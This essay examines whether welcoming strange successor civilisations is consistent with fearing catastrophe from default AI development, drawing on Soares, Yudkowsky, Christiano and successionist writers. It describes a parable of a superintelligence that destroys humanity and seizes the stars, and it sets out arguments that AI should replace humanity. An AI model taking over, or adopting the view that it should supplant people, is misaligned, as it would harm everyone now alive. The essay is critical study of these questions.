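# Can one welcome strange successor civilisations and still expect AI to end in catastrophe?

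## The apparent contradiction, and the terms needed to state it

In debates about the long-term future, a successor is a being or civilisation that takes over from present humanity as the main influence on what happens. It could be our own much-altered descendants, an alien species or a society of machines. Some people look forward to successors very unlike us, with values that have developed beyond today's. Some of these people also expect that AI built by present methods would destroy nearly everything of worth. The two views seem at first to conflict.

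Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. An aligned AI pursues what its makers would ideally want, which may differ from what they want when they switch it on. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its makers would not endorse on reflection. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses "aligned" more narrowly, for an AI that tries to do what its operators want. Default development means building superintelligence with roughly present methods and present understanding. Using the term doesn't imply that superintelligence will be built this way, so someone can expect default development to be ruinous and still think that the methods will improve first.

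### The argument, and where it fails

The puzzle then runs as follows.

1. The best futures may be unrecognisable to people alive today.
2. So we should not lock in present preferences as the standard for all time.
3. Superintelligence from default development would bring about an unrecognisable future, shaped by something other than present preferences.
4. So we have no good ground for calling that future a catastrophe.

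Each premise has some support. For the first, Eliezer Yudkowsky appeals to history in *Cosmopolitan value*. People have often met strangers, found their ways repugnant or confusing, later come to care about them, and learned that the strangers had good things of their own all along. He thinks we should accept in advance that this will happen again. For the second, Christiano summarises the view of people who would let AI systems' values prevail, in a comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a 2023 post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Christiano, they point out that we benefit from past turnover in values, because our ancestors were open, perhaps by necessity, to changes they would sometimes have preferred to avoid. People who fear default AI usually insist on the third premise themselves.

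The problem is in the step to 4, which requires that strange futures be good, or at least not terrible. Premise 1 is only that good futures are strange, which does not entail this. Similarly, great novels surprise their readers, but a page of random letters can be surprising without being a great novel.

Some invented numbers show how little strangeness may count for. Take 1,000 possible futures, of which 10 are excellent, and let 9 of those 10 be unrecognisable to us. Let 891 of the other 990 be unrecognisable too, which is the same proportion. Then

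P(excellent | strange) = P(strange | excellent) × P(excellent) / P(strange) = 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.9 = 0.01.

If strangeness is equally common among excellent futures and the rest, learning that a future is strange should leave its probability of being excellent at 1%. If strangeness were twice as common among the excellent futures, the probability would rise to about 2%. Nobody knows the real proportions, and premise 1 doesn't specify how many strange futures are excellent. For the same reason, the strangeness of a future with AI isn't enough by itself to justify fearing it.

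A defender of the argument can repair it by saying that any judgment that the strange future is bad has to come from present preferences, which premise 2 rules out. This is a better argument, and answering it requires a distinction between moral progress, which is a change of values for the better, and value drift, which is a change of values that need not be an improvement. Someone can leave room for moral progress without accepting every instance of value drift, just as a country can allow amendments to its constitution without letting whoever storms the parliament rewrite it.

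Premise 2 also rules out less than it seems to. It counts against an AI that enforces one decade's preferences forever, but not against aligned AI in the sense given above, since what people would ideally want can differ greatly from what they want now (Yudkowsky calls one version of this standard coherent extrapolated volition). The defender can still ask how to tell progress from drift. That is harder than it looks, because a civilisation whose values had merely drifted would probably approve of the change in retrospect.

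### Who lives in the future, and what happens in it

Much of the dispute depends on distinguishing neutrality about who lives in the future from neutrality about what happens in it. Someone who is neutral in the first sense doesn't mind whether the future's inhabitants are human, alien or digital, which is a demanding moral ideal. Someone who is neutral in the second sense is indifferent to whether those inhabitants flourish, suffer or do nothing at all.

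Let V(p, h) be the value of a future in which population p lives through history h, where h includes how well the lives go. Neutrality about who means V(p, h) = V(q, h) for any populations p and q that could live through h. Neutrality about what means V(p, h) = V(p, k) for any histories h and k. A person can consistently accept the first equation in every case while rejecting the second in nearly every case.

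Total utilitarianism is the extreme case of neutrality about who inhabits the future combined with concern for what it contains. It holds that a future is better the more total welfare it contains, whoever has it. If twenty billion machines replaced ten billion equally contented humans, a total utilitarian would count a gain, at least if the replacement itself did no harm. If the machines felt nothing, she would count a total loss.

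That example also shows how the two questions are connected. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. If machines have no experiences, and if moral patients must have experiences (which some philosophers doubt), then a future with only such machines would contain no moral patients. So even a person with no attachment to biology has good reason to ask whether a successor would be conscious.

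*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts two futures. In the first, AIs have recognisable hopes and dreams, though different from ours. They and various cyborgs settle the galaxy, while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out. The settlers have political squabbles, put up monuments to the great robots of the past, and make art, though it may mean as little to us as *Ulysses* would to a caveman. In the second, a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible, kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It is not conscious, makes no art, and does science only when that helps it make paperclips. It erases the records of human history to use their atoms.

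Humans may be gone in both futures, and both would be strange to us. Someone wholly neutral about who the successors are can still welcome the first and call the second a catastrophe. The essay's later list of what a successor should have (consciousness, distinct individuals, art, philosophy and curiosity) doesn't include DNA.

According to Christiano, people who would let AI values prevail reply that examples like the second story depend on a "wildly unrealistic" premise, that whatever AI systems bring about will be sterile and uninteresting. They have a point. The story shows that a strange future can be worthless, but not that AI would produce such a future by default. The essay's own prediction falls between the two stories.

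*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) makes the same distinction by defining "existential catastrophe" as a future of near-zero value, without mentioning human extinction. Under this definition, a future without humans might not be a catastrophe, and a catastrophe might occur even if the future is full of humans.

An outcome also includes how the successors come to power. The Astral Codex Ten essay imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably just as conscious. The essay still favours fighting them, and says this is probably not prejudice, since nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. It bases this on rights to life, liberty and property, and is most open to replacement by an AI that does not want to replace us by force. A person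 can hold that view without preferring humans as such.

Other people do have that preference. Partiality means giving some beings extra weight because of their relation to oneself, as parents do for their children and citizens often do for their compatriots. Partiality towards humanity is a reason, perhaps a good one, to fear a non-human future, but people can fear default AI without it.

### From world citizenship to digital minds

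Neutrality about "who" has a long history as an ideal, under the name of cosmopolitanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002) traces its first explicit statement in the West to Diogenes the Cynic, who said he was a citizen of the world when asked where he came from. For the Stoics, this meant in practice that one should aim to help human beings as such, and be willing to move abroad if one can serve better there. A strict cosmopolitan sees no special reason to serve compatriots, while a moderate one gives them some extra weight but still counts everybody else. Someone choosing between humans and other minds can take the same range of views.

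In the eighteenth century, the word "cosmopolitan" acquired an ambiguity much like the one in the AI debate. Fougeret de Montbron called himself a cosmopolitan and wrote that "All the countries are the same to me", meaning that he was committed to none of them. Critics treated him as typical. Rousseau complained that cosmopolitans boast of loving everyone so as to have the right to love no one. But this did not describe most defenders of the idea, who meant that we are obliged to consider everyone's good, which is close to the opposite of indifference.

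They disagreed about why it does. Kant counted all rational beings as members of one moral community, while Bentham appealed to utility and others to the capacity for pleasure and pain. The difference hardly matters for relations between nations, since foreigners both reason and feel. It would matter a great deal for a machine that reasons very well but feels nothing, because Kant's criterion seems to include such a machine, while a criterion of pleasure and pain excludes it.

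Peter Singer took the second route. He argued in 1981 that the circle of concern had widened from family and tribe to nation and race, was coming to include all humans, and should expand to include most animals. He had already popularised Richard Ryder's term "speciesism", which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. If species doesn't justify discounting an animal's interests, it is hard to see why origin or material should justify discounting those of an alien or a digital mind. In the sense that matters for the AI debate, cosmopolitan value is what is good when every being that matters morally counts, whatever its species, origin or material.

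Yudkowsky reports that people who have absorbed this lesson often suspect anyone who wants to constrain AI of having missed it. He replies that many alignment theorists are cosmopolitans too, and would be happy with an intergalactic civilisation of non-organic beings enjoying their lives in ways we could not understand. But they predict that a paperclip maximiser would not build one. He says the two sides disagree about "empirical predictions", not about how widely to extend moral concern. This describes some opponents better than others. Christiano complained that it was unclear what Soares meant by "cosmopolitan values", and that this ambiguity obscured most of the substance of the disagreement.

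### The quarrel between Page and Musk

The best-known clash over these questions was between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page, who had been friends for over a decade. International Business Times' *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, which credits The New York Times, places it at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in Napa Valley in 2015. The two argued about the threat that intelligent machines pose to humanity, and Page called Musk a "specieist" (the press spelling) for preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future. According to Walter Isaacson's biography, Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human.

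The details of the story are uncertain. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* gives Isaacson's date as 2013. Musk repeated the story under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, where it suited his case. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the jury OpenAI exists because of the insult. Page's side comes mainly from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, relaying a Wall Street Journal essay, dates the conversation in the book to 2017, the year the book came out. In that account, Page argues that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, that restraining digital minds would be wrong, and that we should let the best minds win.

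On this evidence the two men were answering different questions. The charge of being "speciesist" concerns who inherits the future, and Musk cheerfully accepted it. To say "let the best minds win" is to predict that the winners will be the best in some sense worth caring about. Somebody could agree with Page that species is irrelevant and still side with Musk, on the ground that a contest for resources selects only for the ability to win. *Should The Future Be Human?* starts from the view that an unbridgeable gap in values separates the two camps, then describes some futures that would put its author on Page's side and others that would put him on Musk's.

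Musk has also proposed a way round the choice. He told the court that Neuralink, his brain-chip company, aims at AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis". If humans and machines merged, there might be no separate successor to argue about. The Astral Codex Ten essay is sceptical. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines alone, but now the human adds nothing. Chess is a narrow case, but it gives some reason to think that a merged mind would soon fall behind a purely artificial one, and the question of successors would then return.

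It is hard to say how many people share Page's view. The Wall Street Journal essay calls it a niche position with influential believers. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) denies that it is fringe, partly because an invitation-only symposium drew people from several leading AI companies, but that is weak evidence of how common the view is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes such ideas as gaining momentum.

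Writers on the question take roughly five positions. Soares, Yudkowsky and others welcome strange successors but dread the AI we would get by default, which Soares thinks would create a worse future than a random alien species would. Successionists, among them Dan Faggella, who organised the symposium that Vox attended, hold that replacing humanity with artificial minds would be good, or at least acceptable. Christiano has explored an intermediate possibility, that it might be good to hand the future to an AI with its own aims, even though nobody built it to do what we want. A fourth group gives humanity's own survival a special value that a successor's merits could not simply cancel. A fifth would rather negotiate a compromise, either by handing decisions to AI systems gradually or by dividing the universe's resources between them and us.

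## The case that welcoming strange futures and fearing default AI are consistent

Nate Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger set out both views in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022). Bensinger expanded the essay from a shorter draft and some conversations, but the opinions are Soares's. Soares wants humanity to build sentient minds in silicon with desires and joys of their own, and to meet aliens who strain our conception of what is good. He also expects that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would turn the part of the universe we could reach into a wasteland.

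Soares thinks the best future would probably look unrecognisable, though he adds that some people exaggerate this out of modesty. If someone showed him an excellent far future, he thinks there's a decent chance he would see lots of minds having fun and could piece together the broad outlines, unlike an ancient Roman. So his fear of default AI comes from comparing four ways the future might go, not from AI's strangeness. He ranks aligned superintelligence first, followed by humans without superintelligence, a random alien species, and misaligned AI, and he suspects a large drop in value at each step.

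### Four scenarios and seven outcomes

Bensinger asked Soares how likely various outcomes were in each of the four scenarios. In the aligned scenario, humanity fully solves the problem of aligning superintelligence. In the unassisted scenario, humans never develop advanced AI or radically amplify their own intelligence. In the alien scenario, a randomly chosen species that has solved its own alignment problem arrives tomorrow and reshapes our part of the universe to suit its goals. In the misaligned scenario, humans build and deploy a misaligned superintelligence.

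The table defines seven bins for the outcomes and gives Soares's odds for three of the scenarios, converted to percentages. "~0" means more than zero but less than 0.5%.

| Outcome | Definition | Aligned AI | Random alien species | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future realises at least 95% of its potential value | ~100% | 1% | ~0 |
| Weak Utopia | It falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations | ~0 | 1% | ~0 |
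| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | ~0 | 43% | ~0 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | ~0 | 22% | 10% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | ~0 | 27% | 90% |
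| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but short of Strong Dystopia | ~0 | 5% | ~0 |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |

For the alien species, Soares's odds from Strong Utopia down to Weak Dystopia are 1:1:40:20:25:5, which makes the chance of a Pretty Good outcome 40/92, or about 43%. For misaligned AI, he gives odds of 1:9 between Conscious Meh and Unconscious Meh. His odds for unassisted humans depend largely on whether aliens would eventually overrun them. He calls the numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff, and expects he would find some of them mistaken on reflection. He offers them because they are more informative than words like "likely".

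The two views are consistent as long as Soares's figures could both be true, even if they aren't accurate. He gives a random alien species, which would be a very strange successor, a 46% chance (42/92) of producing a future that is at least Pretty Good. He gives misaligned AI less than 1.5%, since each of the top three bins gets less than 0.5%. Someone can hold both expectations without contradiction because they concern successors with different origins. A critic therefore has to argue that the figures for AI are wrong, and can't object merely that someone who welcomes aliens also holds them.

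Aligned AI should, almost by definition, produce roughly what we would ideally want, since it successfully pursues that. But the definition of misaligned AI doesn't guarantee a bad outcome, because it includes AI whose aims differ only slightly from ours. Soares is therefore making a substantive prediction when he puts almost all the probability for misaligned AI on outcomes no better than "Meh". For that prediction to hold, slight differences must be rare or about as bad as large ones. None of these odds gives the chance that developers will fail to align AI.

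### How firmly the ranking holds

Soares thinks it plausible that a random alien species would do drastically worse than unassisted humans, but he finds this step from humans to aliens much harder to predict than the other two. He asks whether one would rather have a lot of what an alien ant-queen wants or a little poorly implemented fun, and suspects, "non-confidently", that he would choose the fun. Humans are the only technological species anyone has observed, so there is little basis for guessing what others are like.

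His best guess is that more aliens are "brethren", who like totally different things from us in ways we would rightly celebrate, than are like paperclip maximisers. He expects conscious sadists to be fairly rare. He thinks it would be good to meet aliens someday, even though humanity's descendants would then control less of the universe.

Soares guesses that the most common kind of alien is an unconscious one that builds something worth celebrating, and the next most common an unconscious one that builds nothing of interest. Together these would make up at least half of all species. But he gives Unconscious Meh only 27% in the alien scenario, so many unconscious species must end up in better bins, unless they often create conscious beings. He seems to allow that a civilisation in which nobody feels anything could be worth as much as one full of fairly happy people. He finds it plausible that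 humans would, on reflection, prefer a universe of unconscious evolved creatures going about their business to an empty one. A total utilitarian who counts only felt welfare would move those civilisations down to Unconscious Meh. For her, the alien scenario would be worse than the table shows, and closer to misaligned AI.

Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AI mainly because evolution, or something like it, would have shaped their values as it shaped ours, whereas AI is now trained very differently. He expects our values to overlap somewhat with those of many aliens, but little with those of a misaligned AI. However, a mind that shares our concerns is also more likely to make the things we care about go badly. An alien species might care a great deal about conscious experience and want some of it to be painful, while an AI indifferent to experience would probably produce none. Soares acknowledges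 this, but guesses that the overlap still does more good than harm.

His odds alone don't establish that. Give the best possible future a score of 1 and an empty universe a score of 0. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a Weak Utopia scores 0.1, a Pretty Good future 0.01 and both kinds of "Meh" 0. If a typical Weak Dystopia scores −d, the expected value of the alien scenario is

(1 + 0.1 + 40 × 0.01 − 5d) / 92 = (1.5 − 5d) / 92.

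The misaligned scenario scores about 0, so the aliens score higher only if d is less than 0.3. Weak Dystopia covers everything from slightly worse than nothing to nearly the worst that physics allows, so d might well be larger. Someone who thinks that severe suffering outweighs a lot of happiness could accept all of Soares's odds and still prefer the misaligned AI to the aliens. She could do so without thinking default AI would be good, because she would be choosing a near-certainty of almost no value over a gamble.

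### The charge of human favouritism

Soares and Bensinger argue that cosmopolitans can rank human ideals above those of a random alien species without the prejudice they claim to have outgrown, partly because cosmopolitanism is neither indifference nor an average of everybody's preferences. Soares imagines ant-people who would happily kill us and are preparing to annihilate the Fuzzies, a small species that lives on a planet in ant territory and hasn't yet developed advanced technology. He thinks a good cosmopolitan should care about both species and trade with the ants for the Fuzzies' safety, since war is a wasteful way to settle a conflict. But she shouldn't give up some of her compassion for the Fuzzies to compromise with the ants' lack of it. Averaging would require that, because it would weigh the ants' wish to exterminate the Fuzzies against the Fuzzies' wish to live.

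The Blight, a simpler case, has overrun a swath of the universe and vaguely resembles life, but it clearly isn't sentient. Soares would preserve some of it in museums and clean up the rest. Both examples are easy because he stipulates that the Fuzzies deserve compassion and that the Blight feels nothing. He is very uncertain about the value of the worlds that the many possible species in between would create.

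He also argues that cosmopolitan value is complex. It makes many separate demands of the future, and a random species would be unlikely to want something that meets all of them. Half of the powerful aliens might be like the Blight and half like the ant-queens, with both trampling the Fuzzies before they can flourish. If so, putting a random species in charge would lose most of what a cosmopolitan cares about, even if she has no initial preference for humans. This answer depends on the claim that value is fragile.

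Soares holds that no value system is built into the universe. Even if one were, he says, that would give us no more reason to adopt it than if a pile of sand happened to spell out a set of goals in Morse code. When we call present human values flawed, we must mean that they fall short of some standard that our own brains somehow point to. Cosmopolitanism is therefore a human value, but that doesn't make it a value about humans, just as a citizen of one country can sincerely prefer that nobody favour their own country.

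The ant-people help show the difference. They trade with humanity only because they can't kill us, and the humans respond by making cartoons in which ants learn the meaning of friendship. The ants object that evolution gave them no such feelings and that they still long to lay eggs in our corpses, to which Soares replies, "Oh, you cheeky ants!" He would want to treat them kindly whether or not they returned the kindness. In his 2023 post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, humans ask the drones of a similar species whether they are sentient. The drones say that the ant queen is, and they can't see why the question matters. They reply "No, that's a you thing" when the humans ask whether all sentient life naturally respects other sentient life.

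A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, will reject the claim about the stars but can still hold both of Soares's views. She might think that the moral truth favours a great variety of minds, and that an AI built by present methods would either fail to discover this or discover it and not care. But she can't share his reason for being sure that the AI won't arrive at the right values on its own.

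Some partiality may remain in the ranking. Soares says that by "better" he probably means better by cosmopolitan values that also give a fair share to human styles of fun. He expects that in a universe divided between humans and ant-people, the humans and their dealings with the ants would supply the vast majority of the value. If our region were three times as rich as theirs, he doesn't think we should hand over a third of it to make the shares equal. Other species could presumably say similar things about themselves. We would expect humans to rank human ideals first whether or not those ideals are especially good, so the ranking shouldn't do much to persuade somebody who is neutral between us and the aliens. The comparison with misaligned AI is less open to this suspicion, because a universe with no experience and nothing else of interest would score badly by the standards of many possible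 species as well as by ours.

### Complex but worthless

Some people hope that an AI's aims will at least be complicated, and that a complicated future will be interesting. Soares's 2023 post includes a parable about this hope, in which two AI engineers are turning up the computing power on a system that predicts the next word in a text. One says that its values surely won't be simple, and that this is good news because he values complexity. The system becomes superintelligent, burns the humans and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, and then tears apart other stars, including those of young alien civilisations.

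The AI uses the resources to fill galaxies with puppet shows. Vaguely human-shaped figures perform dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. No two of their utterances are alike, so the shows are complex in the technical sense, but the puppets feel nothing and there is no audience. The AI never had feelings either, and it had itself dismantled long ago because that was the efficient way to get more shows.

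The parable shows that an AI could learn from human beings, acquire many complicated drives, and still make something worthless. It gives no reason to think that this will happen, and Soares says in the post that he is mostly stating his position, not arguing for it. He separates narrow desires, such as his liking for vanilla ice cream, from broad ones, such as wanting everyone to have ice cream that they enjoy and wanting aliens to have their alien satisfactions. He would accept AIs without his narrow desires but not without the broad ones, which he thinks other people often assume will appear by themselves.

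### The fragility argument

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives the best-known reason for doubting that they will appear. He claims that any future not shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morals will contain almost nothing of worth. He says a full defence would draw on about three-quarters of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias, so the short version that follows is a rough reconstruction.

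1. A worthwhile future needs many different things, among them conscious beings, enjoyment, variety, and relationships and discoveries that are real.
2. Some of these are individually necessary. If just one is missing, almost all the value goes with it.
3. A superintelligence in control of the future brings about what its goals favour. It keeps other things only if they are useful for those goals.
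4. Usefulness alone won't supply the necessary things in the form in which we value them.
5. Goals that don't come in detail from human values are very unlikely to include all the necessary things.
6. So a future controlled by a superintelligence with such goals will very probably be almost worthless.

Yudkowsky illustrates the second step with minds that have nearly all our values. One lacks only the idea that feelings should be about something real, so it feels that it has found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it hasn't. Another lacks only the value we place on experience, and makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He admits he doesn't know whether this second mind is possible. A third lacks only boredom, and replays a single excellent experience for the rest of time.

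The first step doesn't imply the second. Suppose value has ten components, and x₁ to x₁₀ measure how fully a future realises each, from 0 to 1. Value might be their average, (x₁ + … + x₁₀)/10, or their product, x₁ × … × x₁₀. If nine components are perfect and the tenth is missing, the average is 0.9 and the product is 0. Both formulas contain the same ten components, but only the product makes value fragile. Human values are probably a mixture. Losing humour would be sad, whereas losing consciousness might leave nothing worth having. Yudkowsky himself says only that there is more than one component whose loss alone would be fatal, not that this is true of every component.

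Yudkowsky discusses boredom to support the fourth step, arguing that an intelligent agent need not dislike repetition. He agrees that an agent must try new things to find better options, but says this is useful only up to a point. Suppose an agent has a million turns and a fixed set of options, and can find the best one in about a thousand tries. If it cares only about its total score, it should then repeat that option for the other 999,000 turns. People, however, want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as an accident of how evolution built us. An AI that shared all our other values could fill the galaxies with people having the most exciting experience possible, again and again.

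Yudkowsky presented the wider argument at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. A commenter on a LessWrong post announcing the paper objected that efficient agents do get bored when much of the space of options remains unexplored. Another compared this to saying that such agents get hungry if they need to eat to live. The objector is right that exploration might last a very long time, because a real universe isn't a fixed set of options and an AI spreading through it might keep meeting new problems. But the AI would seek novelty where it served its goals, such as in the design of its engines, and this wouldn't bring variety into anybody's life.

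Another objection is that endless repetition might not be so bad. If the repeated experience is blissful, a total utilitarian should count each repetition as a further gain, and the result could be one of the best futures. So whether boredom is one of the necessary components depends on which moral view is right. Consciousness is a safer example, because people who disagree about repetition can often agree that bliss requires somebody to feel it.

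Yudkowsky picks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities in *In Praise of Boredom*, though he calls trying to choose them a fool's errand. He says that if we lost just one of these, we would lose most of the expected value of the future. But he thinks we might want to befriend aliens who had independently evolved only these three qualities. This standard is much less strict than requiring a successor to inherit human morals in detail.

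Soares's odds raise the same difficulty. His random aliens inherit nothing from us, yet he gives them a 46% chance of a future that is at least Pretty Good, which is hard to reconcile with value being as fragile as Yudkowsky claims. Part of the answer is that "almost nothing" can mean almost nothing compared with what was possible. If Strong Utopia is 10,000 times as good as a universe full of fairly happy lives, then aliens who achieve the latter have lost 99.99% of the potential value and still made something splendid. Fragility in this relative sense is enough to make alignment matter enormously, but not to support the prediction that misaligned AI will leave a wasteland, which requires the future to be no better than an empty one. To support that prediction, Soares needs his further claim that AI training is much less likely than evolution to produce anything we would recognise as good.

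### Random goals and trained ones

The argument is strongest against goals chosen at random. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* puts it in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that specifies a thing. If the shortest specification of humane values takes K bits, and someone picks a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of getting that specification is 2⁻ᴷ. For K = 1,000, this is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Other programs might do nearly as well, which would raise the chance of an acceptable result, but that chance should remain tiny if all the acceptable programs are long.

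Nobody knows K. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, appeals to the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake. Several of its many items look hard to define in a way that separates valuable forms from worthless ones. According to the complexity thesis, no single page of computer code could capture the list. The entry concedes that one can't establish this for certain without first settling some questions about what morality is. A hedonist could say that the true list has one item, pleasure, but she would still have to specify pleasure precisely enough that an AI didn't produce something else.

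Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. If value is complex, an AI needs a lot of information to pursue it, and that information might come from us. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the shortened version of his conference paper, Yudkowsky wrote that a wise strategy would use detailed learning of human values, and inheritance from them, as a basis for further reflection. He was arguing against people who thought that a simple design would be enough, or that constraining our creations was undesirable or unnecessary.

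Present AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains a lot of information about what people value. If an AI already has a good model of human values because it needed one to predict what people write, its goals only have to point to the right part of that model rather than spell the values out. If pointing takes 20 bits instead of 1,000, the chance of picking the right goals at random rises from 1 in 10³⁰¹ to about one in a million. Those odds are still poor, but training also rewards behaviour that people approve of, which should improve them further by an unknown amount.

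But other things in the model may be as easy to point to as what people value, including what they praise, what they reward and what they would write next. An AI aiming at any of these might behave well during training, because they correlate with what people value in ordinary circumstances. That correlation may fail once the AI is powerful enough to create circumstances that no human has met.

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky recounts in *Magical Categories* that he predicted the result would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also make it recognise human expressions reliably.

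Hibbard looks largely right about recognition. Today's systems can easily tell a happy person from a picture of a smiley face. But an AI can know the difference without caring about it, just as a con man can know exactly what his victim wants. If an AI has been trained to seek smiling faces and later learns that its makers meant happiness, that knowledge doesn't give it a reason to change its aim. The puppet shows would be a failure of this kind. The AI in that story learned from human text, and kept the human shapes and the endless variety but not the experience.

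The fragility argument doesn't settle how close an AI trained on human data would come to human values, or whether coming close would be good enough. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has extended the worry to differences between humans, thinks that constantly imagining paperclips may bias the argument. He suggests considering an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. If the value of a future is like the average of many components, such an AI might still make a good future. If it is like their product, the outcome depends on which components the AI got wrong, and by how much.

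## The case for welcoming replacement by artificial successors

Successionists usually compare machines that people might one day build with existing humans, who fall ill, treat one another badly and die. Some appeal to the successors' welfare, some to their descent from us, and some to what having successors could add to our own lives. A person can accept any of these arguments and still dread AI developed by default, as long as the argument covers only successors with qualities that default development is unlikely to produce.

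### Better lives from the same resources

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives the most direct argument from welfare. Shiller concludes that once we can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them.

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for happiness.
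2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. So we will be able to create beings whose lives are much better than ours.
4. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those future beings are.
5. Resources are finite, and artificial creatures could get more well-being out of them than humans do.
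6. So we should let humanity die out and leave the resources to artificial successors.

Shiller takes 1 and 2 for granted. He defends 4 by comparing it with a more widely accepted principle, that we shouldn't take a small benefit for ourselves when future generations would lose far more. Suppose a country ignores global warming because it profits from doing so. The policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who later suffer from the heat would not have existed without it. Most people still think the policy is wrong, even though it is hard to say that it made any of these people worse off if their lives are worth living.

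Someone could accept that principle and reject Shiller's because they think harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. Shiller replies that this distinction is hard to apply when our choice settles who will exist, because we can't raise or lower the well-being of any particular future person, only bring about a better-off group or a worse-off one. He adds that if harms counted and benefits didn't, we might have to reject most policies with large effects on the far future, since nearly all of them do some harm.

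His conclusion is gentler than it sounds. He rules out force and suicide, and doesn't want anyone to stop people from having children. He imagines each human generation being smaller than the last, with the final humans living comfortably alongside their artificial offspring. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely "the good and decent thing" to do.

Shiller considers whether human imperfections make life richer. Overcoming a weakness may well have value, but he thinks it very unlikely that evolution gave us just the right amount of misery, and designers could include any weaknesses that turned out to be valuable. He also argues against perfecting humans instead, because repairing a body that nobody designed for repair is probably harder than starting afresh, and even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. His reply about diversity helps his thesis less, because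 he grants that we could keep small communities of humans if the survival of the species has some value. A successionist who accepts this is defending the transfer of most resources to artificial successors rather than human extinction.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1. Shiller notes that some futurists worry about creatures smarter than us because they may be hard to predict and control, and he finds "something selfish about this fear". But if we can't predict what such creatures will be like, we also can't choose their traits or be sure that they will be happy or even conscious. Someone could worry about this entirely for the successors' sake.

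Suppose successors with the intended traits would get r times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, and the chance that the successors have those traits is p. If a failed attempt produces no welfare, replacement has higher expected welfare than keeping humans only if p × r > 1. With r = 5, for example, p must be above 20%. If the only options were to replace humanity now or never, a large enough r could make the gamble worthwhile even with a small p. But if people can raise p by waiting until they understand what they are building, they would usually do better to wait, because a failed replacement leaves nobody to try again.

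Shiller's argument therefore applies to an AI from default development only if its makers can choose its character and give it a good life, and if it takes over with little harm to people now alive. Shiller says that sceptics may treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. People who fear default AI can accept all his moral principles and reject only the prediction that we will know how to build what we choose.

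### Children of our minds

The argument from descent responds to the worry that we can't control what AI will become by comparing AI to children. Parents don't choose their children's characters in much detail, but they welcome them anyway. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), an essay critical of such views, collects several statements of the idea. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who wrote *Mind Children* (1988), calls future machines our progeny and "ourselves in more potent form". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled". He says we guide and teach children, but they grow into their own beings, and AI will be no different.

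In a 2023 talk, Sutton urged people to embrace succession and prepare for it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that it is inevitable because nobody can decide for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time acquire resources and power. Even if these premises are right, they support only the prediction that some successor will take over, and people may still influence which one does.

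Robin Hanson, an economist who used to work in AI, gives a more developed version in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He claims that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person shape their behaviour and that of their descendants. He says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. He argues that we are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things such as laughter, friendship, art, law and liberty, because we want them to share our world. When AIs help to build better AIs, they will usually pass these tendencies on. He concludes that AIs will carry our genes, and that an instinct to fight them for being strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake".

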